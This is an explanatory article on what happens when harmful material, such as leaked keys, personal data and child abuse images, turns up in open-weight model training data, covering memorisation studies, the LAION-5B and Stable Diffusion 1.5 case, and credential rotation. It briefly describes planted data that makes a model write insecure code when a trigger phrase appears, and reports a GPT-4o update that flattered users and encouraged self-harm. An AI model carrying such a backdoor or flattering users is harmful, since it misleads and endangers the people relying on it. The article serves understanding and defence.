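# What can be done when harmful material is found in the training data of an open-weight model

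## What does a released model keep of its training data?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. Large language models, which produce text, learn from trillions of words and word fragments, mostly from the public web, and nobody reads all of it beforehand. As a result, some developers have learned only after a release that the data contained working passwords, private details about people, or illegal images.

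By the time harmful material is found in the training data, other people already have copies of the model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted 105,029 downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025 alone, ten months after its release. The useful responses at that point depend a good deal on how much of the material the weights have kept. Sometimes they have kept nearly all of it, but quite often no one can find any of it in them.

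### Open release, hosted release and derivatives

In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the network, while in an open release the developer publishes the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts a release as open if the developer publishes the weights, and notes that most such releases leave out the training data and training code. Outsiders worried about a model's training data therefore often have only the weights to examine.

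People who download a model often change it. Some fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, for example to improve its answers to legal questions or to remove its refusals. Others merge it with another model, compress it to fit on a laptop, or convert it to another file format. Each result is a derivative, which its maker may publish under a new name. If the developer later corrects the original model, existing derivatives do not change unless their makers rebuild them from the corrected version.

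Suppose a programmer pastes a live access key, a long random string that lets software log in to a paid service, into code on a public website. A crawler copies the page into a dataset, a developer trains a model on the dataset and publishes the weights, and a user later gets the model to print the key. Someone might then want to fix the original material (here, the key), the dataset, the weights or the outputs. The key still opens an account until the service cancels it. The dataset's maintainers can delete the page and publish a new version, though people who downloaded the old version still have it. The weights may have stored the key, and changing that means altering the model itself (see "Can the material be removed from the weights?"). Whoever runs the model can filter its outputs before users see them.

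A repair in one place does not change the other three. Deleting the page from the dataset does not disable the key or alter weights that people have already downloaded. Cancelling the key stops it from opening anything, but the string remains wherever it was.

### When revocation is possible

Revocation means making something already handed out stop working, without the holder's cooperation. It works only if someone checks with an authority before each use.

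A bank card meets that condition. When a customer pays in a shop, the terminal normally checks with the issuing bank before accepting the payment. Once the owner has reported the card stolen, the bank refuses, so the thief still has the card but can't pay with it. A web certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity to a browser, meets the condition a little less firmly. The authority that issued the certificate publishes which ones it has withdrawn, and browsers consult that information before they trust a site. Both arrangements fail when the check isn't completed. Some terminals approve small payments offline, and some browsers load the page even when they can't get current information, so a cancelled card or certificate can go on working there for a while.

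A downloaded weights file does not meet the condition. Running a model means reading numbers from a disk and doing arithmetic with them, which a computer can do without a network connection. A developer could bundle the weights with a program that asks for permission before every run, but the holder controls the computer and can delete that program or load the weights with a different one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safety filters in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, where they say that a developer can usefully ship filters with the weights but any user can trivially switch them off.

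A developer can replace a hosted model for every user, because every request passes through the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases, the hosted model GPT-4o and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Even if OpenAI removed that model from a download site, every existing copy would still run.

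### What kinds of material cause trouble

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let a stranger act as their owner: read the files, send the messages, run up the bill. The exact characters matter, since a key with one wrong letter opens nothing. Copyrighted works raise a different complaint, that a model may hand out for nothing what the author sells, and here too the complaint is strongest when the wording matches closely. (Whether the weights are themselves a copy in law is a separate matter, for the courts.)

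Personal data exposes people to fraud, stalking or embarrassment. A leaked phone number is harmful only if it is exact, but a medical diagnosis can be revealed in any wording. People also can't change their date of birth after it leaks.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a dataset does harm whether or not a model learns anything from it. Each copy of a real image records a crime against a child, possessing one is illegal in most countries, and sharing it injures the victim again. Image models can cause further harm when people use them to make synthetic CSAM, and modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for this, according to Casper and colleagues. The best-known discovery of CSAM in training data was in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image model Stable Diffusion.

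Dangerous technical instructions, such as how to grow a pathogen, are harmful because of what they enable a reader to do, so a good paraphrase is as harmful as the original. Deliberately planted data causes harm by changing how the model behaves. Someone puts text where a crawler will collect it so that a model trained on it will behave as they intend, for example by writing insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. This doesn't leak anything confidential, and the people who run the model may not notice a problem until someone uses the phrase.

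Testing whether a model can repeat a given string is useful for finding out whether it has kept a leaked key, but much less useful for finding out whether it has kept what a weapons manual teaches. Most of the research measures repetition because researchers can count it.

### Memorisation and the effect of duplicates

A model has memorised training text or images when its weights store them closely enough for it to reproduce them. Extraction is getting the model to output them. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), A. Feder Cooper, who led the study of books above, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is about its outputs, and notes that a model can have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

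A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, picking one, and repeating. To test for memorisation, researchers take a passage from the training data, give the model its opening as a prompt, and check whether the model continues with the same words. By convention, they count only matches of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words. A model's probability of producing a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so even at 90% for each token, a 50-token passage comes out only about once in 200 tries. To reproduce a passage much more often than that, a model has to give almost every token a probability close to 100%, which ordinary fluency seldom achieves.

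Shorter matches in prose can be mistaken for memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict the text without having seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. It completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data correctly for ten tokens. The same test would also flag about 1.84% of comparable passages from articles too recent for the model to have seen, so around a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from predictable text. A random access key is also short, but a model can't predict one from its knowledge of language, so a model that prints a real key in full has almost certainly stored it.

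Whether a model memorises an item depends heavily on how many copies of it were in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Those models had up to 1.5 billion weights, which is small by present standards. A model trained on data with the duplicates removed emitted about twenty times less training text, though a survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), reports a tenfold reduction.

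More recent work has controlled the number of copies directly. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, mixed email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data and then gave each model the words that had come just before the missing address or number. In one experiment they followed the same 50 items through the model Gemma-2-2B:

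| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Share of the 50 items extracted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The number of copies at which extraction rises sharply varies between models. In a related experiment that used different items at each level of repetition, Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the items copied ten times and 62% of those copied fifty times. These numbers probably overstate the danger for a typical web-trained model, since the fine-tuning set was small, the models were trained on it three times, and the attacker already knew the surrounding text. Noor and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise. None of 9,600 extraction attempts then succeeded, but the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on a test of language inference fell from 79% to 47%. A developer has to choose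 this method before training, so it cannot help with a model that has already been released.

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, inserting book passages, biographies and other texts into the training data up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models memorised a text less when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion, and larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. Finished models had not memorised texts inserted only during the first quarter of training. They memorised texts more when the copies were inserted in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

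Their biographies are the closest example here to a private person's data. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already had most of the person's details could almost always get a missing one from their 8-billion-weight model. An attacker who had only the name succeeded much less often. Removing exact duplicates does not fully protect people, because models that Wei and colleagues trained on varied paraphrases of a biography also revealed the personal details in it.

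### How many tries an extraction takes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one failed attempt proves little. Write *q* for the chance that a model outputs a given item on a single try with a given prompt, and *n* for the number of independent tries. The chance that every try fails is (1 − *q*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

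In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call an item extractable when this figure reaches a level the investigator chooses. They reasonably leave that level open, because a developer might accept a risk for stock phrases that it would not accept for personal data.

If *q* = 0.001, an attacker succeeds once per thousand tries on average. For the same item and model, the chance of seeing the item at least once is about 1% after ten tries, 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000), and 95% after 3,000.

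A host can limit how many requests an account makes, as Hayes and colleagues suggest, and can compare each output with a list of known secrets or protected texts before the user sees it. Neither measure is fully reliable. A determined person can open more accounts, and a popular service answers so many people that one of them may get a rare output by accident. Still, the host can keep the number of requests, *n*, low for any one user and tighten its filter as soon as it learns of a problem.

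Someone with a local copy faces neither limit. Another try takes only computing time, no filter blocks the output, and nobody else sees the attempts. Wrong answers may not hurt the attacker much either, since many kinds of secret, such as the phone and card numbers Hayes and colleagues mention, are easy to check elsewhere. An attacker who finds one that works among a thousand candidates has lost little by the other 999.

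The formula can also overestimate the work involved, because it assumes that the attacker samples at random with a fixed prompt. Cooper and colleagues point out in their 2025 study that beam search, a decoding method that follows several promising continuations at once, can sometimes recover a passage with a *q* of around 0.001 almost word for word in a single run. Fine-tuning can also help. Cooper recounts that researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's own service and got it to output pieces of newspaper articles from its earlier training. A host can withdraw a fine-tuning service, but it cannot stop people from fine-tuning a model on their own computers. However, the attacker needs a suitable prompt, and someone who doesn't know what surrounded a secret in the training data may never find one.

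### What open models have kept of books

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues remains the most detailed study of how much open-weight models memorize of particular works. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.001, the *q* of the worked example.

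Most models had kept little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B produced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. But the passages that met the threshold covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, the model had at least a 50% chance of producing the exact words. Given only the opening fragment "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the book, and a short script that prompted for each new chapter, it regenerated nearly the whole novel. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, by a novelist who had sued Meta, was under 0.4% in every model.

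To check that they were measuring memorisation and not just fluency, Cooper and colleagues repeated the test where memorisation was impossible or unlikely. For books published after Llama's training, they found only boilerplate and popular quotations. Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, produced famous quotations that appear all over the web. The low average is therefore accurate, but it is little comfort to an author, or anyone else, worried about one particular item.

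In their 2026 follow-up, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison between a book from the training data and a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. They treated a passage as memorised if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book. They first removed quotations from older sources, which might also have been in the training data. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But passages that could be extracted word for word within 100,000 tries, with 95% confidence, covered only 12.3% of the book. Some of the other memorised passages had probabilities near 10^−21. At a thousand tries a second, an attacker would need almost seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing such a passage once.

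For a leaked credential, the smaller figure matters, because a string that nobody can extract does no harm. That figure is less reassuring when the model has been released and cannot be recalled. Extraction methods improve, as the gap between random sampling and beam search already shows, and a method invented in five years will work on the copies people downloaded this year.

### When the material leaves no trace

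Much of a model's training data seems to leave no detectable trace in the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by rerunning part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose data and training recipe the Allen Institute for AI has published. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one document from each pair to insert, and compared their model with the institute's own, which had trained on otherwise identical data.

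One exposure made a document slightly more probable on average, but individual documents were harder to identify. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of unseen documents, the main test detected 3.8% of those the model had seen once. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source detected 31%. Both results relied on a comparison model that no outsider would have. The main test began to detect most scientific papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. On average, 89% of the effect survived the further training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, which suggests that many derivatives keep what the original model retained.

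A key that appeared once, on one obscure page, may well be unrecoverable from the weights, but nobody can certify that it is. A failed extraction shows only that one method failed with the prompts someone tried. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the text was absent from the training data or from the model. This uncertainty hardly matters for a credential, because the owner can cancel it on suspicion, but it remains for a person's medical record, which can't be cancelled.

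Capabilities are even harder to trace to a source, because they may not depend on any single item. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers that they never inserted also became more probable, by roughly 4% per token, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. A paper's own presence in the data added only about 2%. Similar documents can therefore affect even exact wording more than the document itself does, and the same is presumably true of general know-how.

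Experiments with filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues review studies in which developers removed whole areas of biology from the training data and produced models that knew much less about biological weapons. They note that another attempt, on gpt-oss, had little effect, and suspect that the details of the filtering matter. They leave open whether a dangerous capability can arise from data that every filter would pass as harmless, since models can draw general conclusions from facts scattered across many documents. A developer who finds one weapons manual in the training data therefore cannot assume that the model learned the subject from it, or that a model trained without it would know any less.

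## What happened when abuse images were found in the data behind Stable Diffusion?

The best documented case of harmful material in an open-weight model's training data involves Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links. David Thiel (2023), then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. The non-profit that published the list withdrew it at once, but the model stayed on a major download site for another eight months, and people were still offering copies of it in 2026.

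### The list and the model

LAION-5B contained links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION, a German research non-profit, took the links from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, and published them with captions and some automatic labels. The dataset had more than 5.85 billion entries (LAION, 2023). To train a model on it, developers first had to download the images from the websites that hosted them.

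According to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by the American child-safety charity Thorn, the company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Runway built on work by a research group at a Munich university, and another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing power. Stability AI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, had helped pay for LAION-5B. In The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), Stability AI said it had disagreed with Runway's decision to release the model. LAION could correct the dataset but had no control over the model.

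### How the Stanford team searched without looking

Most American researchers are not allowed to view suspected abuse images, even to check them, so Thiel's team relied on hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of abuse images they have identified, so software can detect a known image by matching its hash to a list, without the researcher having to open it.

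Thiel's team used both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. A cryptographic hash depends on every byte of the file, so it identifies exact copies but fails if someone has re-saved the picture. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so it usually still matches after resizing or compression.

Thiel said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the work began in about September 2023, after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious entries and could not get anyone to act on them. The first sample produced no matches. The team then sent other links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image itself and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. Thiel recalled a default limit of five requests a second. At that rate the whole list would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which entries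 to check.

The team passed its matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff can lawfully view such images and discard false alarms. The team then used the confirmed matches to look for related entries, which it also sent to PhotoDNA. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Software from Thorn looked for abuse images not yet on any list. The team also compared the exact-file hashes in LAION's own records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States.

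By December the team had examined more than 32 million entries, The Register reported, which is about half a percent of the list. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the team found 3,226 suspected items and that outside parties had confirmed 1,008 of them.

### How many there were

Thiel's report described the count as "a significant undercount", partly because the hash lists are incomplete and images disappear from the web. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

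LAION later made its own count, which was lower. LAION (2024) compared hashes of the images in the original dataset with about 16 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, and a further list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. LAION calls this a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the result rules out claims of many thousands.

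The bound covers only images that the hotlines or Thiel had already identified, and LAION used exact hashes, which miss resized copies. Links that were dead in 2024 may well have worked when Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded their images, in or before 2022, so the dead links are less reassuring about the model than about the dataset. Still, both counts put the known material in the low thousands, among more than five billion entries.

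### Whether the images changed the model

An image on the list may not have been used to train the model. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers trained first on the English-language part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion entries, and then on subsets selected for qualities such as image size and attractive appearance. The batch size on the card implies that the first stage used about 485 million images, or about a quarter of the English-language part. Stability AI told The Register that its own models had used a filtered subset, but did not say whether any abuse images remained in it.

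However, the developers took no extra steps to remove duplicates, and in the model card they report some memorisation of images that appeared more than once. The Stanford team found that some of the abuse images were repeated in the data. If Stable Diffusion behaves like the language models in the studies of repetition above, those are the images it is most likely to have memorised.

Thiel's report was cautious about the effect on what the model produces. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, it says that the amount of abuse material does not necessarily mean a drastic influence on outputs, though "it likely does still exert influence". The reason for the caution is that a model can produce such images without having seen any. If it has learned from explicit pictures of adults and from ordinary pictures of children, it can combine the two, and Stable Diffusion had trained on plenty of both.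 (Even removing children's pictures gives only limited protection, according to CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.)

Researchers can hardly test directly how much these particular pictures contributed, because running the kind of extraction test they use on books would mean trying to generate abuse images. The pictures' contribution will therefore probably remain unknown.

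The report recommended that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". This recommendation did not depend on knowing how the abuse images had affected the models. Thiel's argument to Hendrix was based largely on what the models could do and on the harm people were already doing with them, including sexual images that schoolchildren had made of their classmates. His argument would be nearly as strong if the training data had contained no abuse images.

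### The dataset comes down and returns

LAION took down its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before the report appeared. It had learned of the findings from a journalist, and complained that Stanford should have told it first (see "Who should be told, and when, if no fix reaches every copy?"). After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said that European data-protection law required the material to be deleted immediately.

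The Register reported that LAION planned to republish in the second half of January, but it did not do so until 30 August 2024. One difficulty was that simply deleting the bad links would have been dangerous, because the sites that host datasets keep a record of changes, and that record would have been a list of the deleted links. Thiel told Hendrix that he had at first hoped to clean the dataset but had come to think that it needed a much larger overhaul.

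LAION deleted tens of millions of other entries along with the suspect links, so that comparing the old and new versions does not reveal which links were suspect. The reissue, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion entries. LAION checked them against the hotlines' hashes without opening any links. It also removed entries matching 399 links from Human Rights Watch, which had reported that the pictures might reveal private information about children, though they were not abuse images. Researchers must now give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading the list.

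This is a real repair for later datasets, because a developer who starts from Re-LAION-5B will not download the images that the hotlines knew about in July 2024. LAION also urged others who collect images from the web to get hash lists from the same organisations. Thiel thought that LAION could have used such lists from the beginning. Instead, it had relied on keywords and its own image-recognition software, which missed material that the hotlines could already identify.

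LAION asked people who had the old version of the dataset to delete it or clean it. They can clean it by removing every entry that is missing from the new version, but LAION cannot make them do either or find out who has. Thorn later found what appeared to be a copy of the original dataset on Hugging Face, under another user's account, and the site disabled access after Thorn reported it. Copies on private computers have no host that can disable access to them. Some of those computers also hold the pictures themselves, which deleting the list does not remove.

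### The model stays up for eight months

Nine days after the report, Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", but that he knew of no site that had removed any of them. Lloyd Richardson, director of information technology at C3P, said in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) that so many people already had the model on their own machines that "we can't take that back".

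Stability AI had already released a replacement, Stable Diffusion 2.0, with training data filtered to keep out unsafe pictures. According to the Stanford report, many users disliked it, and version 1.5 stayed popular for making explicit images. A developer can offer a safer model, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

In *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024), David Evan Harris and David Willner describe asking Hugging Face and another model-sharing site in the summer of 2024 why they still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model had been downloaded from Hugging Face more than six million times in the preceding month, more than any other image generator there. A Hugging Face spokesperson did not directly answer the question. Shortly afterwards, on 29 August, the model disappeared from Hugging Face. LAION reissued its dataset the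 next day.

Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not removed the model. Runway had, and in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* it called this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. Harris and Willner credit their questions for the removal, and the timing fits, but Runway did not say so. The statement that ABC News quotes does not mention abuse images either, so a user who saw only that statement would have had no reason to delete a copy.

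The removal came 253 days after the report, a little over eight months. Technical difficulty did not cause the delay, since a developer can delete its page on a hosting site in minutes. At six million downloads a month, the number of copies could grow considerably in that time, although the count includes repeat and automatic downloads and so does not measure how many people downloaded the model.

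The other site kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives. Its spokesperson told Harris and Willner that the company did not know what data Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on, and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Runway's removal of the model did not affect any of the derivatives, which Thiel had estimated in December probably numbered in the thousands in total.

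### The copies that replaced it

A community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was on Hugging Face within days of the original's removal. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listing shows that the copy was updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after the removal. About four months later, the listing showed 2.98 million downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from around the same time, also reports more than three million downloads of the model a month on the site.

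That is about half the figure from before the removal. Some users may have given up when the original address stopped working, especially if their software fetched the model from there automatically. Others may have moved to newer models, as they would have done anyway. It is harder to tell whether delisting reduces misuse (see "What does a recall achieve once copies have spread?").

Other copies were still on Hugging Face in 2026. The maker of one calls it a mirror, or duplicate, of Runway's deprecated page. Another is an archive, whose description in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* points to the "exact original hash-identical model", meaning a file identical to Runway's down to the last byte. The archive's stated purpose is to preserve an old model for technical reasons such as testing, and its page showed only three downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face also listed a version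 converted from the community copy for a different software library, so people were still making new derivatives after the original was gone.

Sites could look for these files the way they look for known images. Rebecca Portnoff, who led data science at Thorn, told O'Brien and Hadero in 2023 that hash matching could work for models that people misuse, and that nobody was doing it. Hash matching would easily catch the archived file, but it would miss the same weights in another number format because conversion changes the bytes and therefore the hash. A site would have to add each new version to its list as it appeared.

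### Whether misuse moved to other models

In late 2024 Thorn found that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of making synthetic abuse images in dark-web communities of offenders. The makers of those derivatives had usually trained them further on explicit pictures of adults. In Thorn's sample, photorealistic synthetic images remained about 1% of the abuse files that members shared, but the share of synthetic images that Thorn judged photorealistic rose from 66% in June 2023 to 82.8% in its later analysis.

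People making deepfakes, sexual or otherwise, had begun to use newer models as well. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. The variants were built on both the Stable Diffusion family and Flux, a newer open-weight family, and new ones appeared faster after Flux came out in August 2024. Runway removed its model that same month, so simply comparing the months before and after cannot separate the effect of the removal from the appeal of a better model.

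Across eight model-sharing sites, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses such sites prohibit or restrict. A classifier placed 1,105 of these in a category for sexual content involving minors. Each version and copy was counted separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller. About 41% had mirrors on other sites, and 12% were still available after the original site had banned them. At least one model with more than a million downloads came from a newer family than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

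Misuse has clearly spread to newer models, but none of these studies shows that the removal caused this. They do suggest that removing every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would now achieve less than it might have in December 2023, because someone looking for such a model has many others to choose from.

### The people in the images

The response helped the people whose abuse the images record in some definite ways. Stanford's researchers reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, and work began on taking down the images themselves, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Once a website deletes an image, later crawls cannot collect it from there. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the IWF, told 404 Media that keeping the images out of any one place on the internet, including datasets, "is massive" for a victim.

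It could do much less about the past. People who downloaded the pictures for training may still have them. A hotline could in principle check whether a person's image matches a hash in LAION's old records, but a match would show only that the link had been on the list, not that Stable Diffusion had trained on the picture or kept anything from it.

Offenders also make new images of some victims. Thorn reports that they fine-tune open models on existing abuse pictures to produce more images of the same child, and Richardson told 404 Media that this can happen to people who are now adults. Cleaning LAION-5B would not have prevented this, because the offenders supply the pictures themselves.

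Harris and Willner also object that any use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 revictimises the children in its training data, even if the user asks for a landscape. Thorn argues more technically that every output comes from weights that would be different if the abuse images had not been there. This objection applies even if the model hasn't memorised anyone, and filtering the outputs would not answer it. Thorn wants sites to remove such models until someone has rebuilt them without the abuse images.

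## Why can a leaked password be made harmless when other material cannot?

Nobody could recall the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, or of the abuse images, that were already on private computers. Copies of a password or an access key matter much less because the owner can cancel the password or key, and then no copy works, whether it is on a web page, in a dataset or in a model's weights.

The owner of a leaked password or key can make it harmless by cancelling it and replacing it with a new one, which security engineers call credential rotation. This works because a password or key opens an account only while the company that runs the account still accepts it. Downloaded weights can't be revoked this way because they keep working without anyone's approval.

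### How rotation works

The owner first has to learn of the leak, often from someone who runs a scanner. One scanner, Truffle Security's TruffleHog, searches files for strings in the format of a known kind of key. The format often reveals the issuer. Secret keys for the payment company Stripe, for example, begin with "sk_live". The scanner can then test a key by sending the issuer a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. Without this test, most of the results would be false alarms. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million popular websites for keys to 14 services. TruffleHog flagged about two million strings, of which 1,748 worked.

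Next, the owner issues a new key, moves every program that uses the old one over to it, and cancels the old one. In *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, Kruse advises customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to base the order of these steps on what the key gives access to. If a stranger could use it to read or change sensitive data, the owner should disable it promptly, even though some programs will fail until they have the new one. If it only gives access to public data, the owner can set up the new key first and avoid the interruption. Kruse also suggests disabling a key before deleting it, so the owner can switch it back on if something important breaks. The code-sharing site GitHub gives its users a checklist that includes testing that everything runs on the new key.

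Cancelling the key may not shut out an intruder who has already used it. Kruse warns that a long-lived AWS key can create temporary ones, which last up to 36 hours and keep working after the original is replaced unless the owner cancels them separately. The intruder may also have added a new user to the account. AWS therefore tells owners to search their logs for requests made with the leaked key and look for users, machines and permissions they do not recognise. Hugging Face took similar steps after a break-in in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

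Once the owner changes a leaked password, the old one no longer gives access to anything, even if a model outputs it. The owner can do this without the developer's help and without knowing which models were trained on the page that contained it.

Rotation works less well for keys that decrypt data, because anyone who holds the key can decrypt offline, just as anyone who holds a model's weights can run it offline. A website's private key, which it uses to prove its identity and protect its connections, can be such a key, and replacing it protects only later traffic. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* that someone who has recorded a site's past traffic may be able to read it with the leaked key, particularly if the traffic dates from before sites commonly used a fresh key for each connection.

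### The keys in Common Crawl

Language models are also often trained on text from Common Crawl, the web archive from which LAION took its image links. For *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) ran TruffleHog on the December 2024 archive, which held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. Leon, who works for Truffle Security, counted a secret only if it worked to log in to its service, and found 11,908. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key, for the service WalkScore, appeared 57,029 times.

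Some of these keys may never have been meant to be secret. Demir and colleagues object that Leon did not separate sensitive keys from those that developers can safely publish, and so probably overestimated the danger. They also object that the archive holds only what a web server first sends, so it misses the many keys that scripts load afterwards. This gap is serious for a survey of the web but matters little here, since training on the archive would not expose a model to those keys either.

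Despite the title, Leon did not test whether DeepSeek's models, or any others, could print one of the keys. Developers usually filter a crawl and remove duplicates before training on it, so a key in the archive may not have reached a given model, and a model trained on the key may not have memorised it. A model is much more likely to have memorised the WalkScore key than a key that appeared once, because repetition strongly increases memorisation.

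Leon and colleagues contacted the key issuers with the most affected customers, and together they cancelled or replaced several thousand keys. Ordinarily they would have written to the website owners, but there were about 12,000 websites, many of the owners would not have known what a key was, and so many messages might have looked like spam.

A later scan by the same company covered the public datasets on Hugging Face, about 7.6 petabytes. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 28,110 credentials in the Dolma family, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for training language models. About 44% of the credentials were in more than one dataset, mostly because people build new datasets out of old ones. Someone had pasted one key into a ChatGPT conversation that was captured in a research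 dataset, and the key had spread to 1,131 datasets. Deleting it from one dataset would leave working copies in the other 1,130, but the issuer could disable every copy by cancelling the key.

Deletion fails in the same way for computer code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that many add-ons for AI agents had keys written into their code. After a warning, the maintainers of 107 repositories deleted the keys, but they remained in more than 50 forks, the separate copies that other programmers had made.

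Cancelling a leaked key leaves one lesser problem. A model trained on thousands of programs with keys written into them may advise its users to write programs that way too, and Leon notes that this risk is the same whether or not the keys still work.

### How often owners cancel leaked keys

Most owners of leaked keys seem not to cancel them, even after a warning. The best academic evidence comes from Demir and colleagues, who found that the working keys in their study had been on public pages for an average of 12 months. They emailed the websites responsible, advised them to remove the keys from their pages and cancel them, and checked daily for two weeks. The number of keys still on the pages fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. The number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and 660 of them still worked about six months after the first email.

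Some owners may have thought that removing a key from the page was enough. Demir and colleagues suggest that other keys were no longer in use or could do little damage, and that some would have been expensive to replace because they had so many uses. Several owners who called their keys safe to publish did not know how much access the keys gave.

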